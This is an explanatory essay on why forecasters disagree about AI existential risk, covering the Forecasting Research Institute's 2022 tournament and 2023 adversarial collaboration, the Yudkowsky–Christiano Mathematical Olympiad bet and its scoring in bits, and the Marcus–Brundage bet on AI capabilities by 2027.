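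To check the first stage, two doctoral students worked through 30 summaries by hand and then judged the 200 lines of reasoning the models had extracted from them. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 of the lines without reservation. But they compared the models' work with summaries the models had written, not with the interviews. The later stages, which produce the results in the table, have weaker support. In about a quarter of cases, at least one of the two models had missed a clash that ended up in the final list, and the models agreed on a clash's exact location only 60% of the time.

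The method also has no separate category for disputes about what counts as good evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed such disputes throughout their project. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned participants distrusted historical base rates for something as new as advanced AI. If a dispute of this kind is the source of two people's disagreement, a list of their clashing forecasts will show its effects but not the dispute itself.

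A more basic problem is that most of the guests never answered each other. The pairing ignores dates, so the models may compare an optimist's 2018 forecast with a pessimist's 2026 forecast and count a disagreement even though the optimist has since changed their mind. Cotra could tell Kokotajlo that she had given up the belief he was disputing, but guests compared only through transcripts can't correct each other. The transcripts also don't show whether LeCun would become more worried if he lost the argument about gradual progress. The models label a disagreement a root when it appears not to depend on another. That is a guess about the structure of an argument, whereas a crux depends on what would change a particular person's mind.

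## Organised studies of argument between opposing forecasters

The podcast guests did not have to answer each other, so nobody knows what they would have conceded if they had. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people with opposing views had to answer each other, and it recorded their probabilities during each project. The projects were a tournament in 2022 and an eight-week adversarial collaboration in 2023.

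### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on the main threats to humanity. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists at think tanks. Both groups forecast how likely AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats were to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. Both groups also answered dozens of questions about the nearer future.

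Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that included both experts and superforecasters. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and could revise its own. The organisers rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. They also asked participants to predict each other's answers, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, and there is some evidence that people who predict others' answers well are also good at short-range forecasting.

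The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at 12% and causing extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about the other threats, but the difference was largest for AI. For all causes together, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction among the experts, compared with 9% and 1% among the superforecasters.

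Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months, discussion had not materially changed either side's views. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed a similar pattern across subjects. Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, as with the climate, but disagreed about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe.

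Some participants blamed the quality of the discussion. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he didn't notice anyone with much expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been a poor advocate, because he had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he wasn't ready to explain himself to intelligent people who thought it was mostly hype. Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages dwindle over the months. Alexander suspected that many participants were seeing the arguments about extinction for the first time while also working on dozens of other questions.

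According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because it is easier to predict other participants' answers when your own opinion is close to that of the majority.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's questions have since resolved. The experts' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 concluded that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. This account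 is second-hand, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the account is consistent with the Olympiad result.

The more worried group therefore came closer on the Olympiad question, though it was still off by five years. This doesn't establish that more worried forecasters were more accurate overall, which would require comparing individuals' scores across many questions. Someone could also foresee rapid progress and be quite wrong about extinction, which depends on the goals AI systems will have and how people will respond.

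The error still matters for the low estimates, because many of the sceptics in the 2023 project argued, partly because they expected slow progress, that AI would not become dangerous enough to kill everyone by 2100. If AI is arriving years earlier than they expected, that argument is weaker, whether or not their other arguments hold.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

For the second project, the Institute wanted fewer participants, with more time and better-prepared opponents. It borrowed adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had championed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) quotes his 2003 view that such projects would bring science closer to the ideal of a "cumulative social product". He had published one in 1998 with two psychologists who disagreed with him about regret. Before that, the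 psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had jointly designed experiments to settle whether it matters that people help to set their own goals.

In the usual procedure, each side must first describe the other's position fairly, often supervised by a neutral umpire. The two sides then agree, before anyone collects data, which results would move each of them towards the other's position. Rosenberg and colleagues adapted this procedure to forecasts, for which the data would arrive years after the project ended.

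The researchers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended or approved these 11. The concerned group turned out to be far more worried than the tournament's AI experts had been.

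The researchers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. As extra preparation, the sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The two sides argued mainly on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

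Everyone gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start and again at the end:

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, nearly all of it because the concerned group lowered its median. The change looks smaller on a logarithmic scale of odds, where the gap closed by only 8%. The concerned group's median odds of catastrophe were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

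It isn't clear which way the sceptics moved, because their median forecast rose while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another's final number was higher only because the first contained a typing error.

### Why participants changed their forecasts

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three of the six gave the political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were paying attention, and by the end of the project many leading figures in the field had signed a public warning. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown now seemed more likely. That change accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's mean. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk even more seriously than expected.

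The third is harder to classify. This person lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which had hardly featured in the original forecast. The project may well have prompted that thinking, even though the news about regulation came from outside it.

Of the other three participants who changed their forecasts, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. This is the clearest case of someone changing their forecast because of an argument or fact that could have come up in discussion. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of one. This narrows the gap in the table, though that person might be no less worried than before. The third gave no reason.

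The project had no control group of similar people who gave forecasts in April and May without arguing. Such a group would have lived through the same news, so the researchers could have attributed any extra movement in the participants' forecasts to the discussion. The news happened to reassure the concerned side. If a serious AI accident had occurred in May 2023 instead, the same eight weeks of argument might have ended with the two groups further apart.

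The researchers also made a large change less likely by choosing sceptics who had stayed below 1% after hearing months of argument during the tournament. Nearly all the sceptics were generalists, while the concerned participants specialised in AI or knew it well, so the project can't separate a difference of opinion about AI from a difference between two kinds of forecaster. In groups this small, one unusual participant can also shift the average, as happened when one forecast dropped from 60% to 30%.

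### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The first was that the two sides hadn't properly engaged with each other, as critics of the tournament had complained. The hours participants spent on the project count against this, as do their answers to a final survey, which asked for the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for the danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned participants' case nearly as well. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, wrote in the concerned side's voice and even criticised the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

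The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project. That argument was that humanity's survival would need many things to go right, which is the exact reverse of the sceptics' own main argument. The sceptics also credited the concerned participants with an argument that group rarely used, that society should prepare for very dangerous possibilities even when they are unlikely.

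Most participants were satisfied with the other group (seven sceptics and six concerned participants), but three concerned participants and one sceptic were dissatisfied, and some complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The researchers did not ask everyone directly whether they felt understood. They call the results "moderate evidence" against the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, which seems about right, because a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

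A second explanation, that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030, seems to account for little of the disagreement. Resolving even the best question the project found should close only about 5% of the gap. In the earlier tournament, too, experts and superforecasters could agree about the next few years of AI and still disagree about extinction.

### Near agreement over a thousand years

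The third explanation concerns what happens after 2030. The participants came closest to agreeing when the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included outcomes less extreme than extinction. They asked about six:

- extinction because people misuse AI
- extinction that an AI causes on purpose
- extinction that an AI causes by accident
- the loss of half the world's population
- average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because people misuse AI
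- average wellbeing below 4 out of 10 because of accidents or AI systems with the wrong goals

The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of these by the year 3023 at 40%, and the median sceptic at 30%. They differed greatly over when it would happen:

| At least one of the six outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
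| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which introduced an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, focused mainly on the sceptics' long-term worry. That worry makes "sceptic" a misleading name for some of them. Several also thought even their low forecasts for this century were alarming.

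Comparing only the two headline numbers overstates how closely the groups agreed. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the overall figure. The median sceptic was also still optimistic by the concerned group's standards, since at least three quarters of that group gave humanity the same or a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes.

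Widening the list of harms brought the groups closer together, partly by adding harms that the sceptics found more plausible. The sceptics put the chance that people would misuse AI and cause a large drop in wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, compared with the concerned group's 2%. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the medians were 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the sceptics. Asking instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 brought the groups together much less. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

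Both groups expected AI able to outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but the median sceptic thought there was a 20.4% chance that people would build it by then but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Some sceptics also imagined AI remaining a tool, like the internet, or humans and AI gradually merging in a way that no forecasting question would capture. Others thought civilisation might collapse and recover, and then either control AI or decide not to build it. In follow-up interviews, two sceptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sight and the other senses as people do, because they thought learning from text alone would limit it.

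The forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little weight. In one large comparison involving superforecasters, the average question stayed open for only 214 days. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, another of the researchers, has found that experts' 25-year forecasts can beat simple base rates on some kinds of question, though they are much less accurate than two-year forecasts. The participants were aware of these limits, and one of the sceptics called long-run forecasts of this kind very unreliable.

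### Which claim is extraordinary

The last explanation is that the two groups have different views of the world in general, not just of AI. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that people have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They thought the claim that needed defending was that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

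One of the concerned participants, Teshi, noticed that this choice of starting point can determine the answer. A sceptic lists the steps that would lead to extinction and multiplies their probabilities. With four steps at 50% each, the chance of extinction is about 6%. A worried person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With three of them at 70% each, the chance of survival is 34%, so the chance of extinction is 66%. Neither list looks unreasonable, but the second estimate of extinction is more than ten times the first.

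Breaking the story into more steps makes this worse. Each extra step with a probability below 100% lowers the sceptic's figure for extinction and raises the other person's. Each calculation is valid only if every probability takes the earlier steps into account and the list covers every route to the outcome. The sceptic's list is too short if AI could kill everyone in several ways, and the worried person's is too long if humanity could survive without some of the things on it. Participants could have argued usefully about what belonged on the lists, which is a different question from when AI will reach some benchmark.

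Longterm Wiki reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that some people are more pessimistic about catastrophes in general. But participants disagreed much more about AI than about any other risk, so general pessimism can't fully explain their disagreement about AI.

The main evidence for the worldview explanation is that the concerned participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Institute's summary objected that this shows a general difference only if they also trust such arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only about AI could be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would happen,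 usually in several steps, while those who expect continuity can point to the past.

Someone replied to that comment, accepting the explanation but arguing that it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for needing one. The replier added that if such an argument can't persuade intelligent people with a strong forecasting record to raise their estimate even from 0.1% to 1% or 2%, it probably isn't good enough. This is a serious point against the concerned group's confidence. Its strength depends on how far a record on short-term questions, mostly about politics, carries over to AI, and the tournament's superforecasters did badly on the Olympiad question.

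The Institute has said it would like to find out whether the same difference turns up in other debates, and whether people who distrust theoretical arguments forecast more accurately. It also wondered whether personality plays a part. The sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, so they may be more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience. Nobody has properly tested these ideas, so the worldview explanation mostly covers what the other three explanations left unexplained.

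### Adversarial collaborators in other fields

The usual results of adversarial collaborations can help show whether eight weeks with so little movement was a failure. Isch and colleagues searched for published collaborations, nearly all in psychology and neighbouring fields, and wrote to the 87 people involved in 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied. Most filled in a survey, and the rest gave interviews.

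Of 29 people, 10 (34%) said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 7 (24%) said nobody had, and 12 (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. These included the views that both theories had "evolved a bit" and that the experiments had shown when each side's intuition holds. One scientist said that people don't change their minds much and only become a little more open-minded.

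None of the scientists said the results had favoured the other side. When beliefs did change, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. It is unlikely that everyone who took part was on the winning side. People whose theories did badly may have been less willing to reply, or may not have realised that they had lost.

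The scientists were otherwise enthusiastic. The collaborations were harder than their usual work, but most rated the results as better and none rated them as worse. Most reported little or no personal conflict, perhaps because the arbiters prevented it. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which, and others emailed the two sides separately to negotiate when tempers rose. Of the 29 scientists, 27 said they would do it again, nine of them only with the right opponent or question.

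These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. Isch and colleagues found one project that had broken down, and nobody from it answered. They also had to rely on people's memories of what they had believed. The AI project has better evidence on this point because it recorded everyone's probability at the beginning and the end. Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, has long promoted adversarial collaboration and worked on both of the Institute's projects, so he isn't a neutral judge of the method.

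Leaving out the typing error, 15 of the 22 AI forecasters finished with a different number, so by this count they changed their minds more often than the scientists did. But a scientist whose confidence in a theory moved from 21% to 18% might well report no change in a survey. In both groups, people adjusted their views but hardly anyone switched sides.

A more important difference is that the scientists ran experiments whose results both sides had agreed in advance to take seriously. One team discovered that a decision it had made in its analysis was partly responsible for its dramatic disagreement with an existing model. The AI forecasters had no comparable results in May 2023.

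Even good data may not settle much if the two sides had to compromise on what to measure. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness, explains that researchers look for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction, and may end up testing something peripheral to all of them. It adds that some theories need extra assumptions before they predict anything, so their supporters have little confidence in the prediction and lose little if it fails. The AI project faced the same difficulty, because questions about 2030 that both sides could accept were rarely close to their reasons for expecting or doubting a catastrophe by 2100.

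When the questions resolve, the Institute will be able to say which group forecast the 2020s better. It has left open how much that result should count. Sceptics who are right about 2030 will have earned some trust in their forecasts for 2035, but the concerned participants could reasonably reply that they never expected the catastrophe by 2030.

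## How a bet tests a disagreement, shown on the Mathematical Olympiad bet

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano gave different probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so this question already has an answer, while the Institute's forecasters have to wait until the end of 2030 for most of their answers.

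### How both sides can expect to gain

Suppose Ana gives an event a 16% chance and Ben gives it 8%. Ben sells Ana a contract for $12, under which he pays her $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Ana values the contract at 16% of $100, or $16, so she expects to gain $4. Ben expects to pay out $8 on average, so he also expects to gain $4.

Any price between $8 and $16 would suit them both. A lower price raises Ana's expected gain and lowers Ben's, but the two gains always add up to $8, which is the $100 payout multiplied by the eight-point difference between their probabilities. People who disagree more therefore have more reason to bet. Ana and Ben both expect to gain, but one will lose whatever the other wins, and at least one of them is wrong about the odds.

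Bettors often quote odds instead of a price. At $12, Ana risks $12 to win $88, so the odds are about 7 to 1 against. If she and Ben both accept the bet, an onlooker learns that Ana's probability is above 12% and Ben's is below it, but not by how much.

Aumann's theorem implies that ideal reasoners with a common prior would never make this bet. Ana would learn something about Ben's evidence from his offer to sell, and they would both revise their estimates until neither wanted to trade.

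### How they found a question

In November 2021, in the comments under a transcript of their chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano were still looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky thought he might be more optimistic than Christiano about AI that proves theorems, and asked what Christiano thought such AI would be unable to do within five years. Christiano answered that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%.

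The IMO is an annual contest for school pupils. They get six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Each problem is worth seven points, and a gold medal usually takes about five complete solutions. Christiano had first raised his estimate to "<4%" for the end of 2025, based on his memories of the 2008 contest. He then checked the contests from 2011 to 2020 and found that four solutions had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought a very impressive theorem-prover could have won gold in 2011 or 2015, but probably not in 2013, 2014 or 2016, and he raised his estimate to 8%.

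Yudkowsky reached his number faster than his opponent in the bet, who had spent an evening or so with old exam papers. A reader mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled the 8% and replied that his own probability was at least 16%, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

Hearing Christiano's 1% also made him "nervous", and he thought it had probably moved his overall estimate towards Christiano's, as Aumann's theorem would suggest. But he argued that they should compare the estimates they had formed independently. This is sensible for a test, because if each had adjusted to the other first, they would have had less disagreement left to test.

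### The terms

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after OpenAI announced that it had solved some formal mathematics problems. They covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025:

| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold within its time limits | 8% | 16% |
| An AI built before the contest solves its hardest problem | 4% | No forecast |

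Yudkowsky's forecast was "at least" 16%, which would have let him claim afterwards that he had meant something higher. Christiano emailed him about this and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

Instead of money, Christiano and Yudkowsky staked what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning how seriously people should take each of them in future. Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would perhaps rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, the abrupt change Yudkowsky expects, might rise from 30% to 50%. A silver or bronze medal would change neither, because he already thought one of those fairly likely (about 20%).

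Few people who bet on AI do this, and it is the most useful part of the post, because without it the loser can decide later that the question didn't matter much.

They had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would risk being badly wrong too, but hadn't found a clear-cut example. Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own, such as someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano didn't expect that to happen before the main danger arrived either.

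### Counting the credit in bits

A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and a difference of one bit means one person gave the outcome twice the probability the other did.

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome 16% and Christiano 8%. If none did, Christiano would have given the outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%:

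$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit to Yudkowsky}\qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\text{ bits to Christiano}$$

Christiano rounded his own possible gain to an eighth of a bit. The amounts are unequal because a gold would surprise both men, Christiano more than Yudkowsky, while four years without one would surprise neither. As with the $12 contract, each man could expect to gain by his own probabilities. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

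Bits translate directly into money if both people use Kelly betting, which means staking the share of their savings that makes those savings grow fastest in the long run. Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano each start with $1,000 and trade the $12 contract. Under this rule, Yudkowsky risks about $45 and Christiano about $333. After a gold, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano $667, a ratio of two to one. After four years without a gold, Christiano would have $1,045 and Yudkowsky $955, a ratio of about 1.1 to one.

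The scoring also explains why Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky for a higher probability. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits if there was a gold, but Christiano would have gained 0.4 bits if there wasn't, three times as much as with Yudkowsky's actual forecast.

### Why a bit was too much

Christiano originally wrote in his post that anyone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was none. One reader objected that this didn't follow from the scores and that neither man had put much effort into the question. The reader would have moved to about 1.05 to one after a gold. The year should also matter, since a gold in 2022 would have been far more damaging to Christiano's view than one in 2025.

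Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that the bet was between him and Yudkowsky each thinking for a few hours, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. Other evidence about the two men also overlapped with this result, so an observer who counted both in full would count some of it twice. Christiano moved the sentences about weights into a footnote and added that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

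The low probabilities also made the bet a weaker test. Even if 16% was right, Yudkowsky would lose 84% of the time, so observers can't learn much from a single result about whether 8% or 16% was the better estimate. Christiano had worked out earlier that if he gave 4% and Yudkowsky gave 12% on each of eight questions, and none of the events happened, he would gain one bit in total. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, suggested finding something that Yudkowsky thought more likely than not and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky said it would be "hella difficult" to find anything within five years that he put at 75% and Christiano at 25%. Christiano admitted he was uneasy about the bet for a similar reason, and would have liked his own number to be closer to 50%.

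### Arguments over the wording

The bet borrowed its rules from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that required developers to publish their AI's code before the first day of the Olympiad. Both men dropped this condition because they were predicting what AI could do, not what companies would publish. The condition did matter in a real-money market with nearly the same title, listed in Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*. That market relied on the Grand Challenge and a similar prize to decide the outcome, and traders were paying a tenth of a cent for a contract that would return a dollar if an AI won.

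It was difficult to define the "hardest problem" without seeing the papers. Christiano's rule was to use problem 6, which is normally the hardest, but to use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. A reader pointed out that the people who set the IMO choose problems that are hard for teenagers, and that software could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line. The reader thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest" problem than to win gold. A juror for another olympiad argued the opposite, saying that specialised programs in 2015 could perhaps have scored 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6.

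Christiano partly conceded to both of them, guessing that there was a 10% chance that one of the four hardest problems would be an inequality of a kind that suits machines, and a 50% chance that a serious attempt would solve it. Those guesses imply a 5% chance of a machine solving such an inequality, which is already more than the 4% he had given for all possibilities. He still kept his forecast, because he mainly believed that machines would struggle with the hardest problems, especially those that don't fit a standard method.

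His rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal performance. They solved problem 6 (algebra) but not problem 3 (combinatorics). By the rule, problem 3 was the hardest that year, so Christiano's second prediction still held. The systems also took up to three days on some problems, so they would have failed the time limit anyway.

The most confusing difference was over dates. Christiano had predicted that no AI built before a contest would win gold at it. Yudkowsky had written about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which might allow a company to try the July problems in December. The difference mattered to the thousands of people betting play money on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader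 worried that a company would train a model on the published problems, claim to have filtered them out, and persuade one of the two men. Another wanted to test a new OpenAI model on the 2024 problems and settle the matter months early, but Christiano told traders that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Before the contest, he posted a long statement on Manifold about when he would concede:

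- The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in code for a proof-checker, but only complete solutions would count.
- A company could grade its own AI's proofs if the marks looked defensible.
- It couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

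He added that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the rules had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, but he would accept that they had been predicting different events. Just before the contest started, traders put the chance of a yes at 45%.

### The result

OpenAI and Google both announced in July 2025 that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a forum post that reproduces OpenAI's announcement, three former medallists marked each proof by OpenAI's model and had to agree on every score. The model got 35 points out of 42. The OpenAI researcher who announced the result recalled that in 2021 he had forecast that AI would score 30% on an easier set of mathematics problems by July 2025, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic.

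Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that five solutions were just enough for gold, and both companies' models solved the same five. None of these was harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. In most other years, the same systems might have ended up clearly above or below the gold threshold. Christiano had warned in 2021 that a gold depended heavily on which problems came up. His 4% prediction about the hardest problem seems to have held.

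Christiano apparently conceded. A reader of his original post reported that the Manifold market had resolved as yes "with Paul confirming". Manifold has also shown the question with the result "N/A", dated 9 December, but this almost certainly belongs to a separate sweepstakes version, which the site closed because the criteria were too loose for a sweepstakes market. The N/A notice was already there in spring 2025, while people were still trading on the main version.

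Yudkowsky had said on Manifold that he expected to work out with Christiano how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. Neither seems to have published such an account. There is little doubt that Yudkowsky won the bet, because he won on Christiano's strict reading and the looser reading would only have made winning easier.

But Yudkowsky also thought the event probably wouldn't happen. He won because he gave it a higher probability than Christiano did. One reader had posted an estimate of 30% under the terms in 2022. By the same scoring, that reader beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

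### Gradual or abrupt progress

Christiano had also listed in advance what the bet couldn't test. Few companies had invested in theorem-proving by 2022, so his argument for smooth progress didn't apply to it, just as it hadn't applied to Go. There was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky also didn't disagree much about which methods would work.

Still, Christiano had said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would have taken it as a sign that the speed of progress depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on steadily building larger models. If those rough figures are right, the absence of a gold should have lowered his 30% to about 28%. On the value-of-information measure from the 2023 project, the question scored a little over 1% of the maximum for him, well below that project's best questions. So even by his own account,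 the bet was a fairly weak test of the main dispute, though a gold, the less likely result, would have changed his view a lot.

AI reached gold much faster than Christiano predicted, but its progress doesn't look like a sudden jump from nothing. OpenAI had solved two IMO problems by early 2022, DeepMind's systems reached silver in 2024 with extra time, and gold came a year later. Someone who expects slow, smooth progress can be wrong only about the speed. After the result, one reader of Christiano's post admitted they had "lost track" of the original disagreement, and thought people had confused slow progress with smooth progress because Christiano seemed to expect both.

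Yudkowsky could reply, as he had about Go, that a smooth graph is easy to draw afterwards, and Christiano didn't have one that predicted gold in 2025. This is a fair criticism of Christiano's forecast, but it doesn't make the result evidence for an abrupt takeoff, since Yudkowsky hadn't predicted a jump either.

Christiano explained part of his mistake in the statement he posted before the contest. He said his first estimates were far too low because people tend to overrate the difficulty of tasks in their own field, and because Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast that seemed most wrong. He also wanted to stay consistent with those estimates, which helped keep his final number down. But he thought the larger reason was that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He doesn't seem to have said since whether his forecasts for 2040 or for a hard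 takeoff changed as he had planned. He had planned to change them less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

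## Other bets on AI progress and the limits of betting

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their reputations on their bet about the Mathematical Olympiad. Others have bet money on AI questions ranging from an economics exam to the end of the world, and several of the losers have publicly discussed how they interpret their losses.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

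| Who can do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

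AI can fail at only two tasks. Even if it does everything in the first two rows, Brundage needs two tasks from the last row, including at least one besides the mathematical one.

Let $p$ be Brundage's probability that AI will manage eight. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

$$p\times 2{,}000=(1-p)\times 20{,}000\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{20{,}000}{22{,}000}\approx 91\%$$

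At the odds Brundage was willing to offer, Marcus should expect to come out ahead if the probability of success is below 91%. The terms would therefore suit Marcus whether he thought success almost impossible or quite likely, and the two men later added a note advising readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

Both men also promised to donate their stake whoever wins, so the winner only gets to choose where the loser's money goes. This gives each man less to gain or lose but leaves the 91% unchanged. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400, which is still a ratio of ten to one.

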